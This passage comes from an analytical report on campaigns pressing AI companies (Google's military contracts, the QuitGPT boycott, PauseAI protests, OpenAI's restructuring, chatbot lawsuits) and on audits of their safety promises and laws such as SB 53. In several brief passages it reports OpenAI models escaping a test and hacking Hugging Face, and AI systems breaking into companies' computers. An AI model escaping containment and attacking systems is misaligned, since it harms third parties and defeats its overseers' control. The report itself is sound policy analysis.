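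Staff pressure is the most convincing explanation for Google's withdrawal. No law required the company to stop, and the Pentagon wanted the work to continue. Belfield credits the employees' bargaining power. Few people could build AI systems, and specialists with little experience were earning $300,000 to $500,000 a year, so Google had reason to fear losing them. In March 2026 the New York Times reported that some Pentagon officials were still reluctant to rely on Google because it had withdrawn in 2018.

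The pledge was weaker than the decision to leave Maven. It banned weapons whose "principal purpose" is to injure people, which still allowed general-purpose software that a military customer uses for targeting. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* pointed out that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had not specified how anyone would hold the company to its principles. The only penalty Google faced for breaking them was the risk of another staff revolt.

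Google replaced the principles on 4 February 2025, after six years and eight months. Google's *Responsible AI* cited the spread of AI into everyday life, global competition for leadership in the technology, and the belief that democracies should lead it. Alongside outright bans on weapons and surveillance, the 2018 version had allowed projects with a general risk of harm to go ahead if the benefits substantially outweighed the risks. The 2025 version dropped the bans and applied that kind of test to everything. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the remaining reference to human rights "almost meaningless".

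### The staff campaign of 2026

In February 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to allow "all lawful use" of its models or be treated as a supply chain risk. Anthropic refused to give up its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon then ordered the military and its contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the refusal.

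Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google from signing similar terms. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026), he writes that he didn't expect the company to care if 100 engineers quit, but thought ten people who were hard to replace might be enough. He focused on one such person, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean, who had signed a public pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to act, and Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic.

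Turner also wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body that would report to staff every year. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, asked two senior policy employees to evaluate it, but Turner never heard their verdict. Google signed the Pentagon contract in late April. Under its terms, Google's AI "should not be used for" mass surveillance of Americans, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight, but lawyers told Fortune that this wording does not legally bind the Pentagon.

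| | 2018 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What staff asked for | An end to Project Maven | Refusal of all classified work |
| Signatures on the open letter | 3,000 to 4,000 | About 600, later about 1,000 |
| Google's answer | It let the contract lapse and published a pledge | It signed, and told staff it "proudly" works with the military |

Several things had changed in eight years. According to *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), lay-offs had weakened tech workers' position, and managers hoped AI would replace some engineers. One former employee, who had resigned over Maven, said Google had closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder. Many staff did not know about the deal.

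In terms of Johnston's rule, staff could threaten less damage than before, while conceding to them would do the company more harm. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia had all accepted similar terms, and Anthropic's treatment showed how a company could suffer for refusing. Belfield had expected the conditions that favoured staff in 2018 to largely continue.

Turner's theory about irreplaceable people remains untested, because there is no public sign that Dean threatened to leave before Google signed. Dean left in August, but Turner notes that nothing public connects his departure with the contract. Other resignations also came too late to affect it. One Google director left in June over the military contracts (Collins, 2026, *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’*). In October the engineer Sofia Liguori resigned over the company's work for the American and Israeli governments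 (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*).

Liguori did win a concession. She spoke to reporters despite a lifetime agreement not to disparage Google. About two weeks later, an executive told British staff that the company would not enforce that clause against people who criticise it after leaving, according to *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026). The timing makes her a likely cause, and suing her would have made Google look bad. Google gave up little, but the concession could help later campaigns by making it safer for former employees to talk.

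### The ChatGPT boycott

OpenAI's Pentagon deal set off a consumer boycott called QuitGPT, which urged people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Its organisers told Euronews (2026) that more than 1.5 million people had taken part, but that figure includes people who had only shared a message or signed up on the website. The app data are better evidence. On 28 February, the day after the deal was announced, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, according to Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026). Downloads of Anthropic's rival app, Claude, rose by 51% that day.

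At first OpenAI's executives defended the deal. By 3 March its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "opportunistic and sloppy" and said the company was amending it (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*). According to The Daily Star's *OpenAI faces backlash over Pentagon deal; QuitGPT movement arises*, Altman said the Pentagon had confirmed that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

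OpenAI responded quickly, but the boycott was only part of the reason. OpenAI's own staff were also protesting, and at least one senior employee resigned. Anthropic had just shown that a company could refuse, which made OpenAI's terms look worse. The concession was also partial, since OpenAI kept the contract. Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, later said that OpenAI's terms seemed to include some guarantee against mass domestic surveillance that Google's lacked. But OpenAI has published only part of its contract, so outsiders can't check how much the amendments achieved.

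Users can switch chatbots in minutes, which should make boycotts easy but also makes their effect hard to measure. *Harvard finds just 2.9% of Americans pay for AI* (Lisa, 2026) reports that the biggest providers keep fewer than half of their subscribers for a year. A provider that kept exactly half would lose about 5.6% a month even without a boycott. The low share of paying customers also limits a boycott, because people who use a chatbot for free have no payments to withhold.

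The protesters also wanted different things. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine*, a report on a demonstration at OpenAI in March, found that people online gave reasons ranging from the military contract to artists' rights and data centres' water use. OpenAI could address the first complaint by editing the contract, but no single concession would have satisfied everyone.

### Protests and hunger strikes

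PauseAI wants companies to stop developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks, until effective regulation exists. No leading company has stopped. Volunteers hand out leaflets, give talks and hold demonstrations, according to Huck's *The people fighting back against an AI future*. Some of PauseAI's protests are aimed at governments, including an emergency demonstration in Britain after the researcher Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic, warning that AI could soon wipe out humanity.

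In September 2025 a few activists went on hunger strike, some outside AI companies' offices. Michael Trazzi spent a week outside Google DeepMind in London. He thought a one-day PauseAI protest had been too easy to ignore, and told Transformer that pressure comes from "coming every day, by actually being annoying".

Trazzi asked Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would stop releasing more powerful models if the other leading companies did the same. This was easier to accept than PauseAI's request, because DeepMind would not have fallen behind its competitors. The company did not agree during the strike. By November 2026 some heads of AI companies had voiced support for slowing down, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). The week-long fast a year earlier probably did not cause this, because AI systems had broken into the computers of real companies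 in the meantime.

Confrontation also carries a risk for the rest of the movement. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over a threat that the authorities linked to a member of the group Stop AI. Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence. Experiments on radical groups suggest that disruptive tactics can make moderates look more reasonable, but the experiments did not include threats against people.

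PauseAI has also made narrower demands. In August 2025 it organised an open letter in which 60 British lawmakers accused Google of breaking a commitment on safety testing that it had made at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Google had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model that March and published the model's first safety document weeks later. The lawmakers asked Google for a fixed timetable for safety reports and the names of outside testers. Google told TIME that it was fulfilling its public commitments, but did not offer a timetable.

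This campaign was based on a specific promise by Google, unlike PauseAI's main demand. But there was no agreed definition of "release" and no penalty for breaking the promise, so Google could respond to the complaint by disputing what it had promised.

### OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015 and later added a for-profit arm that the charity controlled. In December 2024 it announced a plan to end that control, which would have made raising money easier. The attorneys general of California, where OpenAI is based, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, have a legal duty to protect charitable assets, so they could block the change or set conditions on it.

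Public Citizen had asked California's attorney general to examine OpenAI's charitable status in January 2024. In 2025 EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of California non-profits, pressed for the charity to receive full value for its assets. In a separate open letter, *Not For Private Gain*, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers asked both attorneys general to stop the plan.

On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control. It said it had decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. That October both officials allowed a revised plan to go ahead on several conditions:

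- The charity appoints the directors of the new company.
- On questions of safety, those directors must put OpenAI's mission ahead of shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the charity can stop the release of a model.
- The attorneys general receive notice of important changes.

The campaigners did not get everything they wanted. OpenAI dropped its cap on investors' profits, and the charity ended up with about 26% of the company's shares.

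OpenAI's explanation supports giving the campaigners some credit, although a company has reason to present a forced change as the result of listening. The attorneys general mattered more, because without their power OpenAI could have ignored the letters. Elon Musk's lawsuit against the conversion added to the pressure. The campaigners probably helped most by supplying arguments and making it harder for the officials to approve the first plan quietly.

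The result has more features of a durable commitment than Google's weapons pledge had. The conditions are written down, and officials outside OpenAI's control can enforce them. But much depends on whether future attorneys general use that power, since enforcement powers can go unused, as the FDA's power to fine drug companies did.

OpenAI also fought back. In 2025 its lawyers subpoenaed several of its critics as part of the company's litigation with Musk. One was the Midas Project, which had published *The OpenAI Files*, a collection of documents about OpenAI's governance. The lawyers demanded information about the group's funding, and OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind its critics. Johnston denied that Musk had funded the group. Whatever the lawyers find, answering a subpoena takes time and money that a very small group would otherwise spend on campaigning.

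### Chatbots and children

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of its characters. The company announced new protections for minors at about the same time and introduced a separate model for teenagers that December, after more families had sued.

In 2025 researchers from two parents' groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, opened Character.AI accounts registered to children and recorded 669 harmful exchanges in 50 hours, or about one every four and a half minutes. That October Character.AI's developer, Character Technologies, said it would bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters by 25 November. In January 2026 the company and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle with several families.

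OpenAI acted faster. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. Within a week OpenAI promised parental controls, and it released them at the end of September.

The first changes at both companies followed the lawsuits so closely that the suits almost certainly sped them up, though engineers may already have been working on some of the changes. The ban on under-18s has more possible causes. In the weeks before it, the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and California passed a law on them. The day before the announcement, senators introduced a bill to keep minors away from such chatbots. Many of the officials involved had heard from the same parents, who may deserve credit for part of that pressure.

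The ban was specific and had a date, but Character Technologies decides for itself which users are adults. Outside researchers could test the ban with new accounts, as the parents' groups did, so it would be easier to monitor than a promise about how a company trains its models. The families' demands also cost little compared with a halt to AI development, since children who use a free chatbot bring in little money.

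### The lawsuit to stop new models

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Irreplaceable Education Fund and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXSI in San Francisco Superior Court. They want a judge to stop the five companies from developing or deploying new AI models. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) emphasises systems that could help spread biological weapons and cyberattacks.

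The claim rests on California's law against unfair competition, which lets courts forbid unlawful or unfair business practices. The non-profits argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems. Their evidence includes cyberattacks by AI systems and the companies' own warnings. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a one-in-four chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

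Private plaintiffs can use this law only if they have lost money or property themselves. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the harms. In 2023 California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in a case against the insurer Aetna. That precedent may get the groups past this requirement, but they would still have to persuade a state judge to halt one of the country's largest industries.

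None of the companies responded immediately to the Associated Press when the groups filed the suit. The case was three weeks old at the start of December, so the campaign had not yet won or lost anything. The suit could be useful even if the plaintiffs lose, because they can demand internal documents, but only if the judge lets it proceed. Such documents were the most valuable product of the early tobacco lawsuits.

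### A statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers objected that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it, and cited its February decision to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026) reported that the signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

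Anthropic depends more than its rivals on a reputation for safety, both to recruit researchers and to stand out. King found that boycotts of admired companies draw far more coverage, which suggests that Anthropic was a good target. The timing also gave the signers a chance to reach investors before Anthropic sold shares to the public. Two weeks later, it was too early to tell whether the statement would change the company's policy, recruitment or share price.

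### Votes on data centres

On 3 November 2026, Americans in ten states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centre construction in various ways, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that voters sided against the industry almost every time. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

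These votes are the easiest results in this field to credit to local campaigns, because the voters' decision is the outcome. Their effect on AI companies is much less clear. Opponents complained mainly about electricity bills, water use and air pollution, so a company could satisfy many of them by paying for its own power or building somewhere else. Neither would slow AI development much, unless so many places refused that suitable sites became scarce.

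A local vote can also fail to stop a project. In May 2026 Fortune reported that a Michigan farm town had voted down a giant data centre for OpenAI and Oracle, and that construction began within weeks. Binding measures should be harder to get around, but state legislatures can often overrule towns, as tobacco companies asked them to do on smoking restrictions.

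## Audits of AI companies' safety promises

Besides their concessions over contracts and chatbots, AI companies have made general promises about safety, mostly to governments. Several groups have tried to check whether the companies keep these promises, but have had to rely mainly on what the companies publish about themselves.

### What the companies have promised

| Promise | Companies | What they owe | Penalty for breaking it |
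|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | 16 | Eight steps, including testing models and protecting them from theft | None |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | 16 at first | A published safety framework with limits on severe risk | None |
| Companies' own safety frameworks | At least 12 | Whatever tests and safeguards the company chose | Fines in California, for the largest developers |
| White House accord, 2026 | 6 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | None |

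Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta, made the White House commitments in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They agreed to test models for dangers with outside experts, share information about risks, and protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also agreed to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made sound and images, publish reports on their models, study AI's harms to society, and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until laws covered the same issues.

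The Seoul commitments, made at an international summit in May 2024, went further. Companies promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level.

The newest promise is the accord that President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed on 29 September 2026. Its text suggests that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody announced any means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

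The accord had no dates until the White House published them in early December. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. The order is also awkward, because companies must hire auditors a month before they need any standards for the auditors to apply.

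The public can at least read the accord. In August 2026 the leading companies also agreed to let the government review their most advanced models, but Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the terms were not public. Without the terms, outsiders can't tell whether a company has broken the agreement.

### Scoring the 2023 commitments

The White House set up no system for checking the 2023 commitments, so a group of academics checked them. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answers them for all 16 companies. It accepts only evidence that a company had itself published by the end of 2024, not leaks or news reports. Two researchers scored each of the 480 answers separately. They agreed on 76% of them, and the whole team settled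 the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). Apple came last with 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had shown that they shared confidential information about risks with the US government. No company had shown that it helped citizens understand the technology, although all 16 had promised to.

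Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters because a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. Eleven companies scored zero. The paper gives the average as both 17% and 23%, because it gives Palantir zero in its text and full marks in its tables. Companies did best on labelling AI-made content, averaging 92%, but many earned their points automatically because they make no audio or image models. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%.

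These scores measure what companies have disclosed, which may differ from what they have done. A company with excellent security that never describes it scores zero, and Wang and colleagues accept that describing security in full could help thieves. But every security criterion had been met publicly by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more. Scores can also be too high. Meta earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

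The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything. The first seven signatories averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business already suited the commitments better. If so, some companies may have promised to do what they were already doing. Scores from before July 2023 would have helped settle this, but nobody collected them.

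Some companies judged themselves more generously than the researchers did. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave points only for information that went beyond public disclosure. Salesforce counted its programme for rewarding people who report security flaws, but had not said that it covered its AI systems. These disputes are hard to settle because the commitments never specified what would count as keeping them. The researchers recommend that future commitments specify this, and that companies report what they have done, perhaps six months after signing. They praise Anthropic for a web page that matches each of its promises to what it has done.

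### Who met the Seoul deadline

It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. In 2025, METR listed twelve companies that had, including ten of the original 16 Seoul signatories. The Midas Project, which also tracks the commitments, noticed that xAI had published only a draft by the Paris summit and then missed its own deadline for finishing it. xAI published the final version in August 2025.

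Some signatories were much later. By June 2026, 16 months after the deadline, the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had not published a framework, according to the Future of Life Institute. The institute also urged the French company Mistral to publish a full framework.

A company can have a safety framework that is weak. The institute's reviewers found no procedure at xAI that ties release decisions to whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. OpenAI's leaders can override the company's safety advisory group. At Google DeepMind, it was unclear who could stop a release without the approval of senior executives. The most important Seoul promise is to hold back a model that is too dangerous. It is also the hardest to audit, because each company sets its own limit and runs most of the tests that show whether a model has reached it.

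### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute grades AI companies twice a year. For the summer 2026 edition, its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, covering 37 topics in six areas. They used public documents, press investigations and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts in AI and its governance then graded the areas they knew best against a fixed standard, and the institute averaged their grades.

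| Company | White House commitments score (Wang and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) | Grade for safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ |
| Google | 77% | C | C |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
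| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

The reviewers graded how safely each company behaves, not how many of its promises it kept, so a company that promised little and kept its word could still fail. The highest grade on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities, was D+.

The institute acknowledges that it has to assume companies' official reports are truthful. It doesn't grade how well companies protect their model weights, because they seldom disclose this. It also keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Google DeepMind told the Guardian in 2025 that outside ratings left out some of its safety work. That is quite possible, though the company could fix this by publishing more.

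The institute also campaigns on AI, which affects what it measures. Two of the ten information-sharing topics reward companies for answering its survey and for endorsing a 2025 statement it organised against building superintelligence. One of the seven reviewers, Sneha Revanur, runs the advocacy group Encode. These ties to advocacy may make the grades harsher, but they probably don't explain the order of the companies, since the academics also put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google ahead of Meta. However, both audits reward companies that publish a lot, so their agreement doesn't prove that the top three are the safest.

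### How Anthropic changed its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023. In it, the company promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. It has revised the policy several times since. In May 2025, shortly before releasing its first model under stricter safeguards, Anthropic narrowed the range of insider threats that its security had to withstand.

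In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's promise to pause even if its competitors did not. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that stopping training while competitors raced ahead would not help anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay development only if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. It also promised to publish regular risk reports and a plan for improving its safeguards.

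Kaplan's argument has some force. If one leading company stops, the others may reach the same dangerous abilities a few months later, and the company that stopped will have less influence over how they handle them. But Anthropic already had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023. Pausing always puts a company with rivals at a disadvantage, so a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it anyway.

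The Future of Life Institute asked Anthropic to reverse the change. Its reviewers complained of a "moving goalpost" across the industry, because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that voluntary safeguards were eroding before governments had replaced them with anything durable. Chris Painter of METR, who had seen a draft of Anthropic's policy, was more sympathetic, but worried that without fixed thresholds danger could increase gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

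The deadline test would have predicted this change, because the cost of pausing rose as Anthropic's business grew, while the only penalty for changing the policy was criticism. Anthropic did announce the change openly, so its critics could respond.

By mid-2026 Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the option of a pause, and the head of Google DeepMind had said he would support one. But these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stop at the same time on terms that everyone can verify. The companies have not specified what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. No company could break such a promise by itself, so an auditor would have nothing to check.

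### Where the law turns a promise into a duty

| Law | Who enforces it | Largest fine | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | State attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | European Commission | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

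SB 53 allows fines against a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework," publish required documents, or report an incident (Public.law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Companies must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to National Law Review. Large developers must also give staff an anonymous way to report dangers.

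The weakness of SB 53 is that each company writes the rules it has to follow. A company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore fine Anthropic for secretly breaking a promise to pause, but not for openly removing it. The fines are also small. For a company with sales of $20 billion a year, a $1 million fine is less than half an hour's revenue, while the largest EU fine would be $600 million.

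New York's law is similar but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. The EU rules depend less on what a company chooses to promise, because they require developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice. Meta refused to sign the code and xAI signed only the part on safety and security, but both still have to obey the law.

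Enforcement of SB 53, California's AI safety law, has barely begun. In September 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group can publicise a suspected violation, but only the attorney general can sue for fines under SB 53.

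The attorney general, Rob Bonta, was already investigating OpenAI over a different matter. Earlier in the year, OpenAI's models had escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the hack it asked the state to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). This may have been an attempt to repair its reputation, but a company that expects to spend more on safety also has reason to want its competitors to do the same.

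California Attorney General Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI on 29 September (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026) and sued the company in mid-November. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. AP's *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit* (2026) reported that the state also objects to deceptive claims about safety. If a court agrees, companies could face penalties for deceptive safety claims as well as for missing documents. In early December, the case was only about three weeks old.

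Private groups have looked for other laws to use. According to Duball, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and a law firm brought a class action over the same hack under California's law against computer crime.

### What outside auditors would add

Under all these arrangements, outsiders mostly learn what companies choose to tell them. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" policy, with protection for whistleblowers, reporting of harmful incidents and evaluation by third parties. SB 53 included the first two but did not require independent audits.

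*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for such audits. Auditors would interview staff and see confidential material, including the inner workings of models, records of training and of important decisions, and how the company divides its computing power. They would examine the whole company because a model can do harm before its release, as an OpenAI model did when it escaped from a test. Auditors would compare their findings with the company's own policies, the law and industry best practice.

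The proposal sets out four levels of assurance. The best current audits reach only the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The proposal recommends the second level as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and check more of it themselves. At the highest, they could rule out any serious deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet technically possible, so even a well-run audit today can't prove that a company is hiding nothing.

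Such audits could answer some of the questions that the public scorecards could not:

- A company could prove that it protects its model weights without describing its security to thieves.
- Auditors could read test results that the company never published.
- They could see whether managers had followed the framework when a model came close to a danger threshold.
- They could report any change that made an earlier finding out of date, such as a new model.

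Most auditors depend on fees from the companies they inspect, which gives them a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and to wait before taking a job at a company they have audited or auditing a company they have worked for. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop around for a friendly auditor. The proposal also calls for an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke bad auditors' accreditation, modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Some of the paper's many co-authors work for groups that test AI models and could gain business from the proposal, but these rules would apply to them too.

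The accord has few of these protections so far. Each company picks its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, so it could pass by setting easy ones, as with the chemical industry's certificates. The auditor's findings go to a committee of the company's own board, and publishing them is not among the steps due by the end of January. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by a working auditor, argues that the accord needs rules for auditors, partly because careful auditors will otherwise lose business to careless ones.

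## How far the evidence carries over to AI

Because AI companies' promises are so recent, advocates look to older industries for guidance, but they disagree about which lessons apply.

Jamie Harris's 2023 proposal relies mostly on evidence from the animal movement. He reports that it won about 3,000 company policies in ten years, and that companies kept 88% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2022. He also cites his research on other movements, in which opponents of the death penalty disrupted the supply of lethal injection drugs and pressure campaigns probably led Starbucks to join Fair Trade schemes sooner. In his view, AI safety has experts who advise governments and volunteers who protest, but few groups with permanent staff who press particular companies for specific changes. Since AI safety had money and the animal movement had experienced campaigners, he suggested that AI funders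 pay some of those campaigners to work on AI safety temporarily.

Harris's evidence now looks weaker, because companies had kept only 64% of the cage-free pledges due by the end of 2025. The gap he described has narrowed a little since Tyler Johnston founded the Midas Project. But according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, almost no major AI safety organisation has tried coalition-building or activism.

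### Genetically modified crops as a model for a pause

Another researcher, on a summer programme run by the Existential Risk Alliance, studied European protests against genetically modified (GM) crops to see whether protest could bring about a pause in AI development. The study, also from 2023, was based on 70 to 80 hours of reading and a survey of six historians.

Between 1996 and 1999, opposition to GM crops rose from 46% to 65% in France and from 33% to 51% in Britain. In 1997 several governments banned crops that the European Union had approved. The British supermarket Iceland dropped GM ingredients in March 1998, and other big chains followed within about a year. In June 1999 five countries refused to approve any new GM crops, which began an unofficial moratorium. By 2018 European farmers grew GM crops on less than 100,000 hectares, compared with more than 70 million in the US.

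Like AI, GM crops were new and profitable, had rich companies behind them and had not yet caused a disaster. The study concluded that protest could win an AI pause, but that a short-term win was unlikely because no party in power wanted one. It predicted that campaigns against AI companies would win safety policies at most. One successful campaign is weak evidence, though, and one of the study's reasons for optimism no longer holds. Biotechnology companies spent more than $140 million on American lobbying between 1998 and 2003, and the study suggested that AI companies were probably not spending at that level. In August 2025 a network of political funds supporting the AI industry launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer.

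A reader raised a different objection, that nearly all plant scientists think Europe was wrong to restrict GM crops so heavily. The researcher agreed. A campaign can therefore defeat a powerful industry even when the campaigners' fears are mostly mistaken, so past victories provide little evidence about whether today's fears of AI are justified.

### Tactics that AI companies share with older industries

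*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies resist regulation. Regulatory capture means that an industry steers the rules, or the officials who enforce them, towards its own interests and away from the public's. Drawing partly on research about tobacco, drug and oil companies, the paper lists 27 mechanisms of capture, from private meetings with officials to paying for academic research. It identifies 249 instances in 100 news articles. The most common kinds were attempts to shape public debate and ways of getting round existing laws. About half the articles included an argument that served to justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

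These counts are rough. Two researchers read each of the 100 articles separately, and before discussing their answers, they had identified none of the same mechanisms in 35. The counts also depend on which articles were chosen, since lobbying appeared in 40% of the 25 articles from the researchers' own collection but in only 3% of the 75 Reuters reports found by a systematic search. The list includes ordinary lobbying and hype, which often fail to change a rule. Birhane and colleagues say they did not measure whether any tactic worked, so their study is evidence that AI companies use older industries' methods, but not that these companies have captured their regulators.

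Their remedies, which also come from older industries, include binding rules for meetings between officials and companies, much like those in the tobacco treaty's guidelines, and protection for research from industry influence. They admit that campaigns against tobacco, drug and oil companies have often fallen short, and that a government already under an industry's influence is unlikely to adopt such rules. In that case they recommend public pressure, citing the 2021 campaign that helped persuade the US government to support a temporary waiver of trade rules on patents for Covid treatments and vaccines.

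### Where the comparison holds and where it fails

No single past industry resembles AI in every respect, so the best comparison depends on the question.

| Question | Closest past case | Furthest past case |
|---|---|---|
| What does conceding cost when rivals may not follow? | Better Chicken Commitment: an expensive change to the main product | Cage-free eggs at McDonald's: a small extra cost for one ingredient |
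| Can customers leave? | GM crops: campaigners reached seed companies through supermarkets | Cigarettes: many customers were addicted |
| Can outsiders check the ask? | Infant formula: the two sides dispute what counts as promotion | Trans fat: a laboratory can measure it |
| Is the harm visible? | GM crops: no disaster had confirmed the fears | Garment factories: Rana Plaza killed 1,134 people |
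| Do countries compete over it? | Climate change: each country fears the cost of acting alone | Trans fat: no country gained by keeping it |
| How fast must change come? | AIDS drugs: patients were dying during the negotiations | Abolition of slavery in Britain: about 50 years |
| Do insiders share the critics' fears? | BP: the company publicly accepted the climate problem | Tobacco: executives denied under oath that nicotine was addictive |

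### Competition and customers

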